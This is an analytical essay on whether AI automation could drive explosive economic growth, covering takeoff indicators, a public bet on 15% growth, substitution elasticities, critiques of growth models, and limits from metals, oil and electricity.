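Damage from attacks would have to be very large to slow growth much by itself. A constant yearly loss of 5% of output would lower growth only in the year it began, and output would then grow as fast as before from a lower level. To reduce average growth over fifteen years from 12% to 10%, the yearly loss would have to rise to 24% of output by the end. GDP would also hide part of the harm, because it counts spending on repairs and security as output.

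Cyberattacks could hold back growth more by slowing the adoption of AI than by the damage they cause. A hospital or power company that fears an attack may keep AI out of its most important systems for years, even if none comes. Cyber risk would then be another reason to doubt that automation will be fast, more than a separate obstacle to growth.

### The data so far

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus set out six signs that an economy is approaching a "singularity", a point after which growth keeps accelerating. Capital would easily replace labour. Productivity growth would rise, and so would the amount of it that official accounts miss. Capital would grow faster than output and earn a rising share of income, and information technology would make up a rising share of capital. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

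Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* brings part of this up to date. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It drops the others because two are hard to measure and the capital-output ratio could move either way. A fully automated economy might produce more from each unit of capital, which would make the ratio fall. With additions of its own, the lab's Takeoff Tracker follows twelve indicators, which stood as follows in June 2026:

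| Evidence of takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Computing and communications equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of total factor productivity and of output per hour; real interest rates; energy use; capital's share in the electronics supply chain; the highest such share in any industry |
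| Contradictory | None |

The lab sees no decisive evidence of takeoff. It compares each of twelve indicators with simulations based on that indicator's behaviour up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. A reading in the top 5% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15% as mild. Five indicators qualify, two as strong evidence and three as mild. Twelve unrelated indicators would produce two or three such readings by chance, so five is slightly more than expected. But these indicators are related, and both of the strong ones are continuing trends that started long before today's AI. The lab compares them with their 2010 levels, so an old trend counts as evidence if it continues.

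Of Nordhaus's three remaining tests, the capital share gives strong evidence that growth will accelerate, information equipment gives mild evidence and productivity gives none. Productivity is probably the most important of the three, because capital can take a larger share of income without output growing faster.

The supply-chain figures come closest to measuring whether machines can reproduce themselves. They show the share of spending on a product that goes to the owners of capital, counting every supplier. If that share reached 100%, machines would be making the product without any paid human work. In electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly. Real interest rates should also rise if savers expect to be far richer soon. They are somewhat high by past standards, but within their normal range.

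More recent figures look much the same. Messer's *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (2026) argued in October that the AI boom was not yet visible in productivity data, and would not be until companies stopped using AI mainly to cut costs and began building new things with it. US output grew at an annual rate of only 1.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu's *AI正在重写经济增长* (2026). The investor Cathie Wood responded by predicting double-digit growth, because the amount of text and data that AI models process had increased 25-fold in a year. Huxiu objects that GDP measures the value of what people buy, and that earlier booms in fibre-optic cable and mobile data did not raise GDP proportionally. Wood's firm assumes productivity growth of 5–7% a year, but US productivity grew only about 3% a year during the internet boom.

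AI already has a large effect on GDP through investment. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) cites a report that AI-related capital spending added 1.39 percentage points to US growth in the year to September 2026. Kotlikoff (2026), in *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*, calls AI essentially the only thing driving US growth in recent years. But a new data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, whether or not it ever makes anybody more productive. Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. To add eight points a year, AI spending would have to increase by about 8% of GDP every year, and it would soon make up most of the economy.

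GDP could miss some of AI's benefits. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) points out that companies often record the cost of training a model as an everyday expense, although the model is a lasting asset. The IMF concludes that the data can overstate what AI contributes now and understate how much it helps the rest of the economy. One quarter's figures should therefore be read with caution, but growth of 10% a year would be hard to miss for long.

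None of these data rule out the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios from the same point in mid-2026, and the paths hardly separate before the end of 2027. Productivity figures would be poor in 2026 under every scenario, so they are little help in telling which one is coming. Equally poor figures in 2029 would rule out the extreme scenario.

### A bet on 15% growth

AI insiders and economists have argued about double-digit growth for several years without coming much closer to agreement. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may differ less in their beliefs about AI than in their starting beliefs. Moll and Imas suspect that people in the industry extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. Neither explanation, even if true, would show who is right about growth. In August 2026,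 some of the people involved bet money on the question.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet in which the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on fast growth, and Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. The fast-growth side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. That peak is the highest level in any quarter at least one year earlier, so a rebound from a recession does not count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population.

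EconoTimes reported in November that Moll's part of the bet had grown to $80,000 against $20,000. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined the fast-growth side, and Robin Hanson was supporting the side against it. Hanson's position is consistent with his own model of explosive growth, provided that computers able to do human jobs don't arrive until after 2033.

At odds of four to one, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%, so its members can consider the bet worthwhile even if they think they will probably lose. The stakes rise with inflation but not with incomes, and this side gets paid only if the country has just become much richer, when extra money is worth less to its members. They may therefore need better odds than four to one.

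In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, output per person would rise by about 16% in the year to January 2030, just above the 15% the fast-growth side needs to win. That would prove Moll and Imas wrong about the timing, but it would not show that growth had become explosive. The threshold for explosive growth is 30%, double what a win requires, and a single fast year could come from a burst of office automation that soon ran out.

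If Moll's side wins the bet, the prediction of fast growth by 2033 will look mistaken, and models that made it will lose credibility. The win would be much weaker evidence about the effects of full automation, which would remain untested if robots still couldn't do most physical work by then. The bet also covers only about half of the fifteen years that Moll and Imas write about, and their side could win even if growth were 12% a year and rising when the bet ended.

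## The case that the answer depends on poorly known parameters

Most forecasts of both fast and slow growth come from closely related models. Trammell and Korinek, Jones and Tonetti, and Korinek and colleagues all combine capital and labour in much the same way, and their results differ largely because they use different numbers. Some critics see this as a problem for the whole debate. They accept the models' logic, but argue that nobody knows the inputs well and that small changes in them turn modest growth into explosive growth. If so, economists can use the models to work out what explosive growth would require, but not to predict whether it will happen.

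According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), forecasts made in the past three years of how much AI will add to yearly economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%.

### How much depends on one elasticity

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour shows the problem most clearly. Suppose that capital grows without limit while the workforce stays the same. If the elasticity ε is below 1, capital's term in the standard constant-elasticity formula shrinks to nothing, only labour's term remains, and output approaches

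ceiling = today's output × (labour share)^(ε/(ε − 1)).

With a labour share of 60% and an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the ceiling is 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times today's output. The exponent is −4 at an elasticity of 0.8 and −9 at 0.9. The table's figures are illustrative calculations from the formula, not published forecasts.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling on output (today = 1) | Output with 100 times today's capital |
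|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 4.8 |
| 1 | None | 6.3 |
| 1.1 | None | 8.0 |

An economist who measured the elasticity at 0.9, give or take 0.1, could not tell whether machines would raise output eightfold or without limit. The same arithmetic applies to natural resources and any other input that machines cannot increase.

But the ceilings overstate the problem for the next few decades. At an elasticity of 0.9, the economy would need almost 200 million times today's capital to get even halfway to its ceiling. The last column is more relevant. If capital increased a hundredfold over 20 years, output would grow by 6.6% a year at an elasticity of 0.8 and by 9.6% at an elasticity of 1. That gap is large, but too small to separate stagnation from explosive growth.

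An elasticity above 1 doesn't make growth explosive either. At an elasticity of 2, each unit of capital would eventually produce only 16% of what it does now. If the capital-output ratio is 3 today, an economy that reinvested all its output would then barely replace the 5% of its capital that wears out each year. Explosive growth requires machines to take over the tasks that labour does, which changes the weights in the formula as well as the elasticity.

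The elasticity is also hard to measure for AI in particular. Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates from 0.3 to 0.7, but these describe ordinary capital. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies, found no direct estimates for AI in Latin America, so it tried values from 0.8 to 1.6, on both sides of the threshold. For the elasticity between tasks, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that models of AI-driven growth usually use 0.5 to 0.67, but it allows for anything from 0 to 0.83. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations.

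The elasticity of substitution between computing power and human researchers at AI companies is even less certain. It helps determine whether automated researchers could speed up AI progress when chips are scarce. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimated it in two ways. When they counted all the computing power a company had, their checks gave values from about 0.9 to 2.6, so researchers could replace computing fairly easily. When they counted how many experiments the company could run at the scale of the largest models, the values were between −0.8 and 0. A negative elasticity has no meaning in this formula, so the second result amounts to no substitution. One of the checks used only 16 observations, each covering one company in one year.

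### One formula and two forecasts

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, and separately Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, used the same formula to forecast how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. Acemoglu's answer was 0.66% and Aghion and Bunel's was 6.8%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out their inputs side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
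|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Product: productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |

Each input differs by at most a factor of three between the columns, and either column is defensible. But Aghion and Bunel chose the higher value every time, and the formula multiplies the inputs, so the differences compound.

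Estimates of the cost saving are particularly inconsistent. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios with productivity gains of 35% to 57% on the tasks for which people use AI, based on field trials and leading firms. An estimate based on people's conversations with Anthropic's Claude implies that Claude makes them almost five times as productive. Field trials measure real work, so they are probably the better guide to what firms gain today, but their results will quickly become outdated if AI keeps improving.

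Yet this formula can't produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs. Even if AI could do every task for free and firms used it for all of them, the gain with Aghion and Bunel's labour share would be 57% over ten years, or about 4.6% a year. The formula is an approximation that works well for small changes, and it leaves out machines that build more machines. The choice of formula therefore matters more to the dispute over explosive growth than the tenfold gap between these two forecasts.

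### The reviews of Davidson's report

Several economists reviewed Davidson's 2021 report in detail. Benjamin Jones, who developed the task model with Aghion and Charles Jones, thought the report was balanced and clear but considered growth of 30% a year very unlikely.

Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so it might rise tenfold again, to 30%. Benjamin Jones answered that this ratio is extremely sensitive to the ancient growth rate, which nobody knows well. If ancient growth was 0.03%, it has since risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would suggest that 300% growth is possible. If it was zero, the ratio is infinite. Whichever figure is right, growth has risen by about 3 percentage points, and it has never risen by anything close to 30 points.

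Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive and became less inclined to rely on it. But an economist in 1600 who applied Jones's test would have ruled out 3% growth, because growth had never risen by more than 0.3 percentage points. Davidson also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted while world output doubled several times, which would exclude arbitrarily low ones. The example from 1600 is a good reason not to dismiss 30% growth out of hand, though, as Davidson also said, it is weak evidence that such growth will happen.

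They also disagreed about what happens if AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Benjamin Jones calculated that income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson, using an elasticity between tasks of two thirds, calculated that output would quadruple. Jones did not state an elasticity, but the same formula gives a 50% gain at about 0.37. If the change took ten years, it would add 4% a year to growth in Jones's version and 15% in Davidson's. Neither calculation accounts for the workers AI displaces. If they all moved to the other half of the tasks, output would reach three times its original level in Jones's version and eight times in Davidson's, or 12% and 23% growth a year. This is probably the best example of the critics' point, because both elasticities are within the range that economists use.

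Benjamin Jones also doubted that more machines would always mean more output, even under full automation. Twice as many self-driving cars would not get anyone across town twice as fast, and might cause traffic jams. Faster travel needs better vehicles, and inventing them takes experiments as well as thought. His argument seems right for many services, but less so for the industries that would have to grow first, since a second steelworks can make as much steel as the first.

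How long the growth lasts also matters. At 30% a year, people would be about 700 times as rich after 25 years and 250 billion times as rich after a century. Jones found a single decade of such growth more plausible. Davidson suggested that some of it could come from giving everyone what the rich already have. World output per person was about $10,000, so raising everyone's consumption to $1 million a year would be a hundredfold increase, which takes 18 years at 30%. Jones replied that this is a different problem from advancing the technological frontier. Poor countries often fail to use existing technology because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and nobody had explained how AI would solve these problems. Davidson answered that a shortage of skilled work also keeps countries poor, and that AI could relieve it fairly directly.

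Another reviewer, Anton Korinek, has built models that can produce explosive growth. But in *Comments on GWP Growth*, he warned that growth models summarise processes economists don't fully understand, so nobody knows how long the patterns will hold. For example, the largest living things stayed tiny for billions of years and then grew rapidly until the dinosaurs. Extrapolating that trend would predict animals tall enough to touch the moon by now. The warning applies to a curve in Davidson's report that fits world output since 10,000 BCE well and reaches infinity in 2047. Korinek gave some weight to steady growth continuing, some to acceleration, and significant weight to neither pattern holding.

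### Models far from the data they explain

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but struggles to imagine growth of 30% a year lasting long. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Hammond argues that the results of Davidson, and of Erdil and Besiroglu, depend on a "knife edge". The AK model requires capital's exponent to be exactly 1. Diminishing returns eventually stop growth if the exponent is slightly lower, and output goes to infinity if it is slightly higher.

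A small error in the exponent changes growth only moderately in the first few decades but completely in the distant future. Suppose that the stock of machines starts out growing at 30% a year, with new machines adding 35% and wear removing 5%. When the stock is a hundred times as large, it is still growing at 30% if the exponent is 1, at 39% if it is 1.05 and at 23% if it is 0.95. At 0.95 growth eventually stops, but only after the stock has multiplied by about 80 quadrillion. A larger error is much more serious. At 0.77, the exponent in Hanson's model, growth would already have fallen to 7% when the stock was a hundred times as large, unless machines also became cheaper or better.

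Korinek is less troubled by knife edges in general, because any theory that makes predictions has to impose exact restrictions on the world, as Newtonian physics does. He thinks those restrictions should be judged by whether they are plausible and fit the evidence.

Hammond also doubts the estimate of 0.32 for returns to research, expecting them to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. Growth would then accelerate only if capital's exponent were above 1, instead of above 0.68. Hammond cites a finding that American research productivity halves every 13 years, but the 0.32 comes from the same research and already allows for that decline. Returns may get worse than the past trend, as Hammond predicts, but the essay doesn't estimate how quickly.

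Hammond also objects that gains from scale in one business need not add up across the economy. A pizzeria that reinvests its profits may make pizza more and more efficiently, but people eventually want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza are of limited use for making those. This is a good reason to doubt that growth would keep accelerating. It is a weaker objection to fast but steady growth, which requires only that a second copy of the whole mix of industries would produce as much as the first.

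Hammond's broadest complaint is that economists who fit growth models to historical data are often just fitting curves. Hammond quotes the economist David Deming, who found that two studies with different assumptions together attribute "somewhere between 0 and 100 percent" of income differences between countries to people's skills. Economists even dispute the shape of past growth. Thomas Philippon argues that productivity rises by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, and that in the United States this amount has changed only once in 130 years, around 1930. If so, AI might increase the yearly amount, in which case percentage growth would jump and then slowly decline.

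In a debate with Besiroglu, Matt Clancy raised an objection that does not depend on any particular parameter. Economists simplify their models in ways that make little difference to the economy they are studying. Clancy argued that the further they extend a model beyond that economy, the more likely one of these simplifications is to matter. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow automation. An AI might have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice, because the data would arrive no faster. Crops take time to grow, and many professions require a licence. Rival advertisers and lobbyists could use AI mostly to cancel out each other's efforts. Clancy did not think any of these would prevent explosive growth alone, but thought that together they probably would.

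Besiroglu replied that money and intelligence could get around many such delays. A company could, for example, launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of launching one, seeing it fail and trying again a year later. Clancy found this speculative, and it is, but so is the list of bottlenecks. Besiroglu also argued that even if AI learned only three quarters of all tasks, automation could raise output by a factor of ten or a hundred. If machine work is unlimited and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, the standard formula implies that output would rise about sevenfold at Jones and Tonetti's elasticity between tasks of 0.3, tenfold at about 0.4 and a hundredfold at about 0.7.

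Clancy and Besiroglu both assumed AI that could do most or all human work, but Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10–20% and Besiroglu put it at 65%. By the end of their exchange, Besiroglu thought any estimate from 25% to 75% was a reasonable reading of the evidence. Clancy observed that their disagreement about models might also be a disagreement about AI. Someone who doubts that pure reasoning can predict how an economy will change has some reason to doubt that AI could transform the economy by being good at reasoning.

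Calculations based on industrial data also depend on poorly known parameters. Growth stayed fast in most of Binder's tests, but every test assumes full automation and full reinvestment. Grilo remarks that Binder shows fast growth is possible, not that it is likely, and this applies to any calculation of this kind.

### The same doubts about slow growth

Uncertain parameters do not justify confidence in slow growth. Davidson found that most forecasts of world output to 2100 assume technology will improve at a constant percentage rate, without deriving that rate from anything deeper, so they are not evidence that the rate won't change. Acemoglu's forecast also rests on uncertain inputs, and higher but still defensible values would make it ten times as large.

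Expert opinion is of limited help. In the survey that Davidson considered the most thorough, every expert was 90% sure that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, but they rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10 on average. The organisers showed them growth rates for the twentieth century and did not mention earlier accelerations or AI. Forecasts of slow growth are supported by 150 years of fairly steady growth, which is good evidence about the next few years but weaker evidence about an economy with machine labour.

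Some results hold across wide ranges of parameters. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh show that growth in their model always becomes explosive if both production and research are automated enough. The other parameters affect how much automation is needed, but not whether some level of automation would be enough.

Epoch AI's GATE model produced faster growth than its builders expected, so they tried to slow that growth by adding three assumptions: companies capture only part of the value of their AI research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. The builders concluded that the results are less sensitive to parameters than they had thought.

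A robust result is still unreliable if it comes from a bad model. GATE's standard version predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI calls far too aggressive to be plausible. It also implies the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. Epoch AI says the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. It still draws a sensible conclusion from the model, that putting the chance of explosive growth this century below 1% or above 99% is overconfident.

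So the results that hold up best concern what happens once machines can do nearly everything, and the parameters matter most before then. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The typical member of every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. The experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how fast AI would progress, so better forecasts of AI progress alone would leave much of the dispute unresolved.

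The table lists the main parameters apart from natural resources and saving, which bring uncertainties of their own.

| Parameter | Range in the literature | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | 0.3–0.7 for ordinary capital (Jones and Tonetti's sources); 0.8–1.6 tried for AI (*Cheaper AI, More Informality?*) | Higher values raise growth; at 1 or above, output has no ceiling |
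| Elasticity between tasks | 0–0.83, usually 0.5–0.67 (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*) | Higher values make partial automation more valuable; matters little once machines do every task |
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20% (Acemoglu) to 60% (Aghion and Bunel); 100% under full automation | A larger share raises growth |
| Share of exposed work that firms automate | 23% (Acemoglu) to 50% (Aghion and Bunel) | A larger share raises growth |
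| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% to almost 400% (Korinek and colleagues' sources) | Larger gains raise growth, but remaining human tasks limit the effect |
| Pace of automation | 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year in the past (Jones and Tonetti); no agreed figure for AI | A faster pace fits the same gain into fewer years |
| Capital's exponent after automation | 0.77 (Hanson) to 1 (AK model) | Lower values make growth fade as machines multiply |
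| Returns to research | 0.32 for the US economy; falling towards 0 (Hammond); about 5 for semiconductors (Trammell and Korinek) | Higher values make growth accelerate |
| Elasticity between computing and researchers | About 0 to 2.6 (Whitfill and Wu) | Higher values let automated research speed up AI despite scarce chips |
| Computing cost of a machine worker | $3,300 (Binder) to $150,000 (Erdil and Besiroglu's high case) | Higher costs slow growth |

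## Whether natural resources would hold growth back

Machines can build more machines, but they can't make more land or copper ore. Most of the growth models discussed so far leave out these fixed factors. Fixed factors matter because a second copy of every factory in the world would have to share land and ore with the first, so it would probably add somewhat less output than the first did.

### A fixed factor in a growth model

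Trammell and Korinek add natural resources to their model of full automation. Once machines do almost all the work, output is

Y = T × K^(1 − r) × W^r.

T is the level of technology, K is the stock of machines and W is the fixed quantity of natural resources. The resource share, r, is the part of total income that goes to the owners of those resources. Since W never changes,

output growth = technology growth + (1 − r) × machine growth.

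If people reinvest a constant share of output, machines and output end up growing at the same rate. Replacing machine growth with output growth and rearranging gives

output growth = technology growth ÷ r.

If technology improves by 1% a year, a resource share of 5% allows growth of 20% a year, and a share of 10% allows 10%. If technology stops improving, growth eventually stops too. The formula also explains why Hanson's model gave growth of only 4.3% when computer prices stayed constant. The weights in that model leave 0.23 for inputs that investment can't increase, and 1% divided by 0.23 is 4.3%.

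The formula describes growth in the very long run. For the first few decades, growth depends much more on how fast machines can copy themselves than on the resource share, so a forecast for that period doesn't need a very accurate estimate of the share. Suppose that the resource share is 5%, the saving rate is 20%, depreciation is 5% and each machine initially produces one unit a year. Output then grows by about 15% in the first year and 16% in the twentieth. It takes about 65 years to get halfway from the initial rate to the long-run rate of 20%, and by then the economy is tens of thousands of times its original size. If each machine initially produces three units a year instead, growth starts at 53% and is still 45% after ten years.

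A small resource share would not stop growth from accelerating either. A 5% share lowers capital's exponent from 1 to 0.95, well above the threshold of 0.68 that Erdil and Besiroglu found for accelerating growth. The resource share would have to exceed 32% to prevent acceleration.

### If resources are hard to replace

These results assume that the elasticity of substitution between resources and everything else is 1, which keeps the resource share constant. If the elasticity is below 1, output has a ceiling. The formula used earlier for a fixed workforce gives this ceiling, with the resource share in place of the labour share. The table assumes an initial resource share of 5% and a constant supply of resources.

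| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling on output (today = 1) | Output with 10 times as much of everything else | Resource share at that point | Output with 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 92% | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6.9 | 34% | 17 |
| 0.8 | 160,000 | 8.6 | 9% | 66 |
| 1 | None | 8.9 | 5% | 79 |

At an elasticity of 0.8, the ceiling is too high to matter to anybody alive today. At 0.3, the economy could not even quadruple.

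When natural resources limit output, people can still raise it by extracting more each year or by getting more out of each tonne of metal or unit of energy. Output can then grow about as fast as the growth rates of extraction and efficiency added together. Trammell and Korinek conclude that even with this limit, automating both production and research would bring a substantial period of accelerating growth before resources slowed it down.

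### What resources cost and how easily people replace them

Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, put the resource share of world income at under 5%, and at about 3% in 2019. They count fuels and minerals in the ground, timber, cropland and pasture, but not land under cities or things that nobody pays for, such as a stable climate. The share rises and falls with fuel prices but has had no trend since 1970.

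Over the same period, the world's labour and capital grew much faster than its use of fossil fuels, farmland, fresh water, timber or wild fish. If resources were hard to replace and nothing else had changed, their share of income should have risen. Because it didn't, Eden and Kuruc's method implies a long-run elasticity of about 1. But they were studying the effects of population size, and their argument relies on future populations staying fairly close to past ones. It therefore gives little evidence about an economy with a hundred times as many machines.

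Another, less reassuring explanation for the flat share is that resources may be hard to replace, but inventors have found ways to use less of them just fast enough to keep the share from rising. Trammell and Korinek favour this explanation because estimates of the elasticity are often much lower over short periods than over long ones.

*Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2019) finds both effects in US data on fossil fuels since 1949. When fuel prices jumped, fuel's share of income rose almost proportionally, because firms could hardly cut their fuel use in the short run. The estimated one-year elasticity of substitution is about 0.05 by one method and 0.005 by another. With an elasticity of 0.05 and a resource share of 5% of income, an economy with unlimited machines but no extra fuel could raise its output by only 17%.

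Over longer periods, people adapted. Fuel-saving technology improved by 0.1% a year before the 1973 oil shock and by 2.5% a year afterwards, while progress in using capital and labour slowed. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson expect fuel's share of income to settle at about 7%, or about 14% if they estimate the trade-off between these two kinds of progress from medium-run trends. Without new fuel-saving technology, that share would eventually approach 100%. The 2021 version of their paper also finds that fuel is very hard to replace in the short run but much easier to replace in the long run.

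The effect of resources on explosive growth is hardest to judge over intermediate periods of five or ten years. Hassler and colleagues mention an energy model that uses an elasticity of 0.4 over ten-year periods. At that value, with a 5% resource share and a constant resource supply, output could not exceed 7.4 times today's level. An economy growing by 30% a year would reach that limit in less than eight years. A fast-growing economy would therefore need a lot more resources, and its growth would depend on how much the Earth can supply and at what cost.

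### Metals from poorer ores

Damon Binder's appendices to *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimate how much more capital the mining industry would need as the economy grew. Almost all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use in buildings, cables and equipment. Doubling the world's capital would therefore take about another 800 million tonnes, unless builders used other materials instead.

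Miners generally take the richest ore first. The average grade of copper ore, the percentage of copper in it, has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. Halving the grade means digging up and crushing twice as much rock for the same amount of copper, so Binder assumes that the capital needed for mining doubles too. Smelting costs stay the same, because mines concentrate the ore to a standard grade before smelting. The assumption that mining capital doubles is approximate. A study of 34 metals found that energy use, including smelting, less than doubles when the grade halves. Another found that energy use for mining and milling alone more than doubles, because poorer ore also needs finer grinding.

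The table shows how many times as much mining capital each tonne of metal would need, with no improvement in technology.

| Metal | Economy 2 times today's size | 5 times | 10 times | Ways round a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Hardly needed |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Hardly needed, but smelting takes a lot of electricity |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Hardly needed |
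| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | Aluminium in most electrical uses |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | Deposits on the deep-sea floor |
| Cobalt | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | Batteries without cobalt |
| Rare earths (dysprosium) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Weaker magnets, or motors without rare earths |
| Platinum metals (iridium) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Other designs of the equipment that uses them |

These increases would hardly affect growth, because mining metals uses only a small part of the economy's capital. With plants running round the clock, Binder puts the growth rate before construction delays at 0.79 a year. That rate would fall to 0.77 if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed ten times as much capital, and to 0.75 if they needed twenty times as much. Binder estimates that realistic increases for all metals over the first few doublings would lower the rate by about 0.02.

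Binder's copper estimate for a tenfold economy is probably too optimistic, though. If such an economy used copper as today's does, it would have about 8 billion tonnes in use, so miners would have to extract another 7.2 billion. The US Geological Survey figures and related estimates that Binder cites put total copper resources at only 5 to 6 billion tonnes, including undiscovered deposits. Known reserves, which companies can mine profitably at today's prices, are 980 million tonnes. They would last 43 years at today's output of about 23 million tonnes a year. If mine output grew by 30% a year, the reserves would last about ten years, and the whole 5 to 6 billion tonnes would last about sixteen.

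Costs could rise abruptly past that point. In ore with more than about 0.1% copper, most of the metal is in separate mineral grains that a mill can sort from the rest of the rock. In poorer rock, the copper atoms are scattered through ordinary minerals, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder accepts that the smooth cost estimates probably stop being reliable once the economy has grown about tenfold.

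Copper would probably still not stop growth, mainly because aluminium can replace it in cables, motors and transformers. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones. The main drawback is the energy needed to make the metal, about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne. Replacing 800 million tonnes of copper cable with 400 million tonnes of aluminium would take about 6,000 terawatt-hours, or about a fifth of the electricity the world generates in a year. That is a lot, but it would be needed only once for each doubling of the economy.

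Substitutes for some of the scarcest metals perform worse. Dysprosium, which helps strong magnets work at high temperatures, is found mixed with other rare earths. To get the dysprosium it needed, a fast-growing economy might have to mine 50 to 100 times as much of these other metals and throw most of them away. The alternative is ferrite magnets, which store about a tenth as much magnetic energy. Using them could make robots heavier or less efficient, since robots need compact motors, but it would still be possible to build them.

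The speed of mining is a more serious problem than the amount of metal in the ground. Doubling the copper in use within two years would take about 400 million tonnes a year, 17 times what mines produce now. Binder's fastest-growing economy would need less at first, because it expands the industries that build machines and leaves out most others. But Binder's construction delays don't include the time to find new deposits or get permission to mine them.

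### Oil and what would replace it

Fuel is harder to accumulate than copper, because people burn most of it. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil so far, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that roughly 500 billion barrels went into building the capital that exists today.

Building a second set of that capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the oil people would burn for transport and heat in the meantime. That is possible, but it would use up most of the cheap oil. Onshore fields in the Middle East break even at about $27 a barrel, US shale at $55 and Arctic fields at $90. An economy five times today's size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, which is more than is left.

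Natural gas would last longer, since people have used only about 16% of it. It would become a serious constraint once capital reached eight to ten times today's level. There is enough coal for many more doublings, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder therefore also models an economy that runs entirely on electricity. Electric motors use energy more efficiently than combustion engines, so replacing all fossil fuels would raise electricity demand by only 42% in the model. The table gives yearly growth rates with plants running round the clock, before accounting for construction delays.

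| Source of all electricity | At 2023 costs | At projected 2030 costs | At projected 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind without storage | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The rate is 0.79 with today's fossil fuels and 0.58 if oil and gas need five times as much capital. The rows without storage are too optimistic, because factories that stopped when the sun set or the wind dropped would lose much of the benefit of running day and night. A real grid would mix several sources, which should reduce the need for batteries, but it would also need more power lines and backup.

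Binder's main estimate, a doubling every 14 months, seems too fast in light of this table. Its allowance for poorer deposits and the end of fossil fuels lowers growth only from 0.79 to 0.70. At 2030 costs, switching to nuclear power lowers it to about 0.50, and switching to solar with batteries lowers it to about 0.45. If construction delays then slowed growth by the same proportion as in Binder's main estimate, the economy would double every 20 to 22 months.

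That is still far above 0.26, the threshold for explosive growth. But if robots and computing also cost ten times as much as Binder expects, a similar rough adjustment gives a rate of 0.22 to 0.25, just below the threshold, even with no household consumption. Energy is therefore much more likely than metals to determine whether growth is explosive or only very fast.

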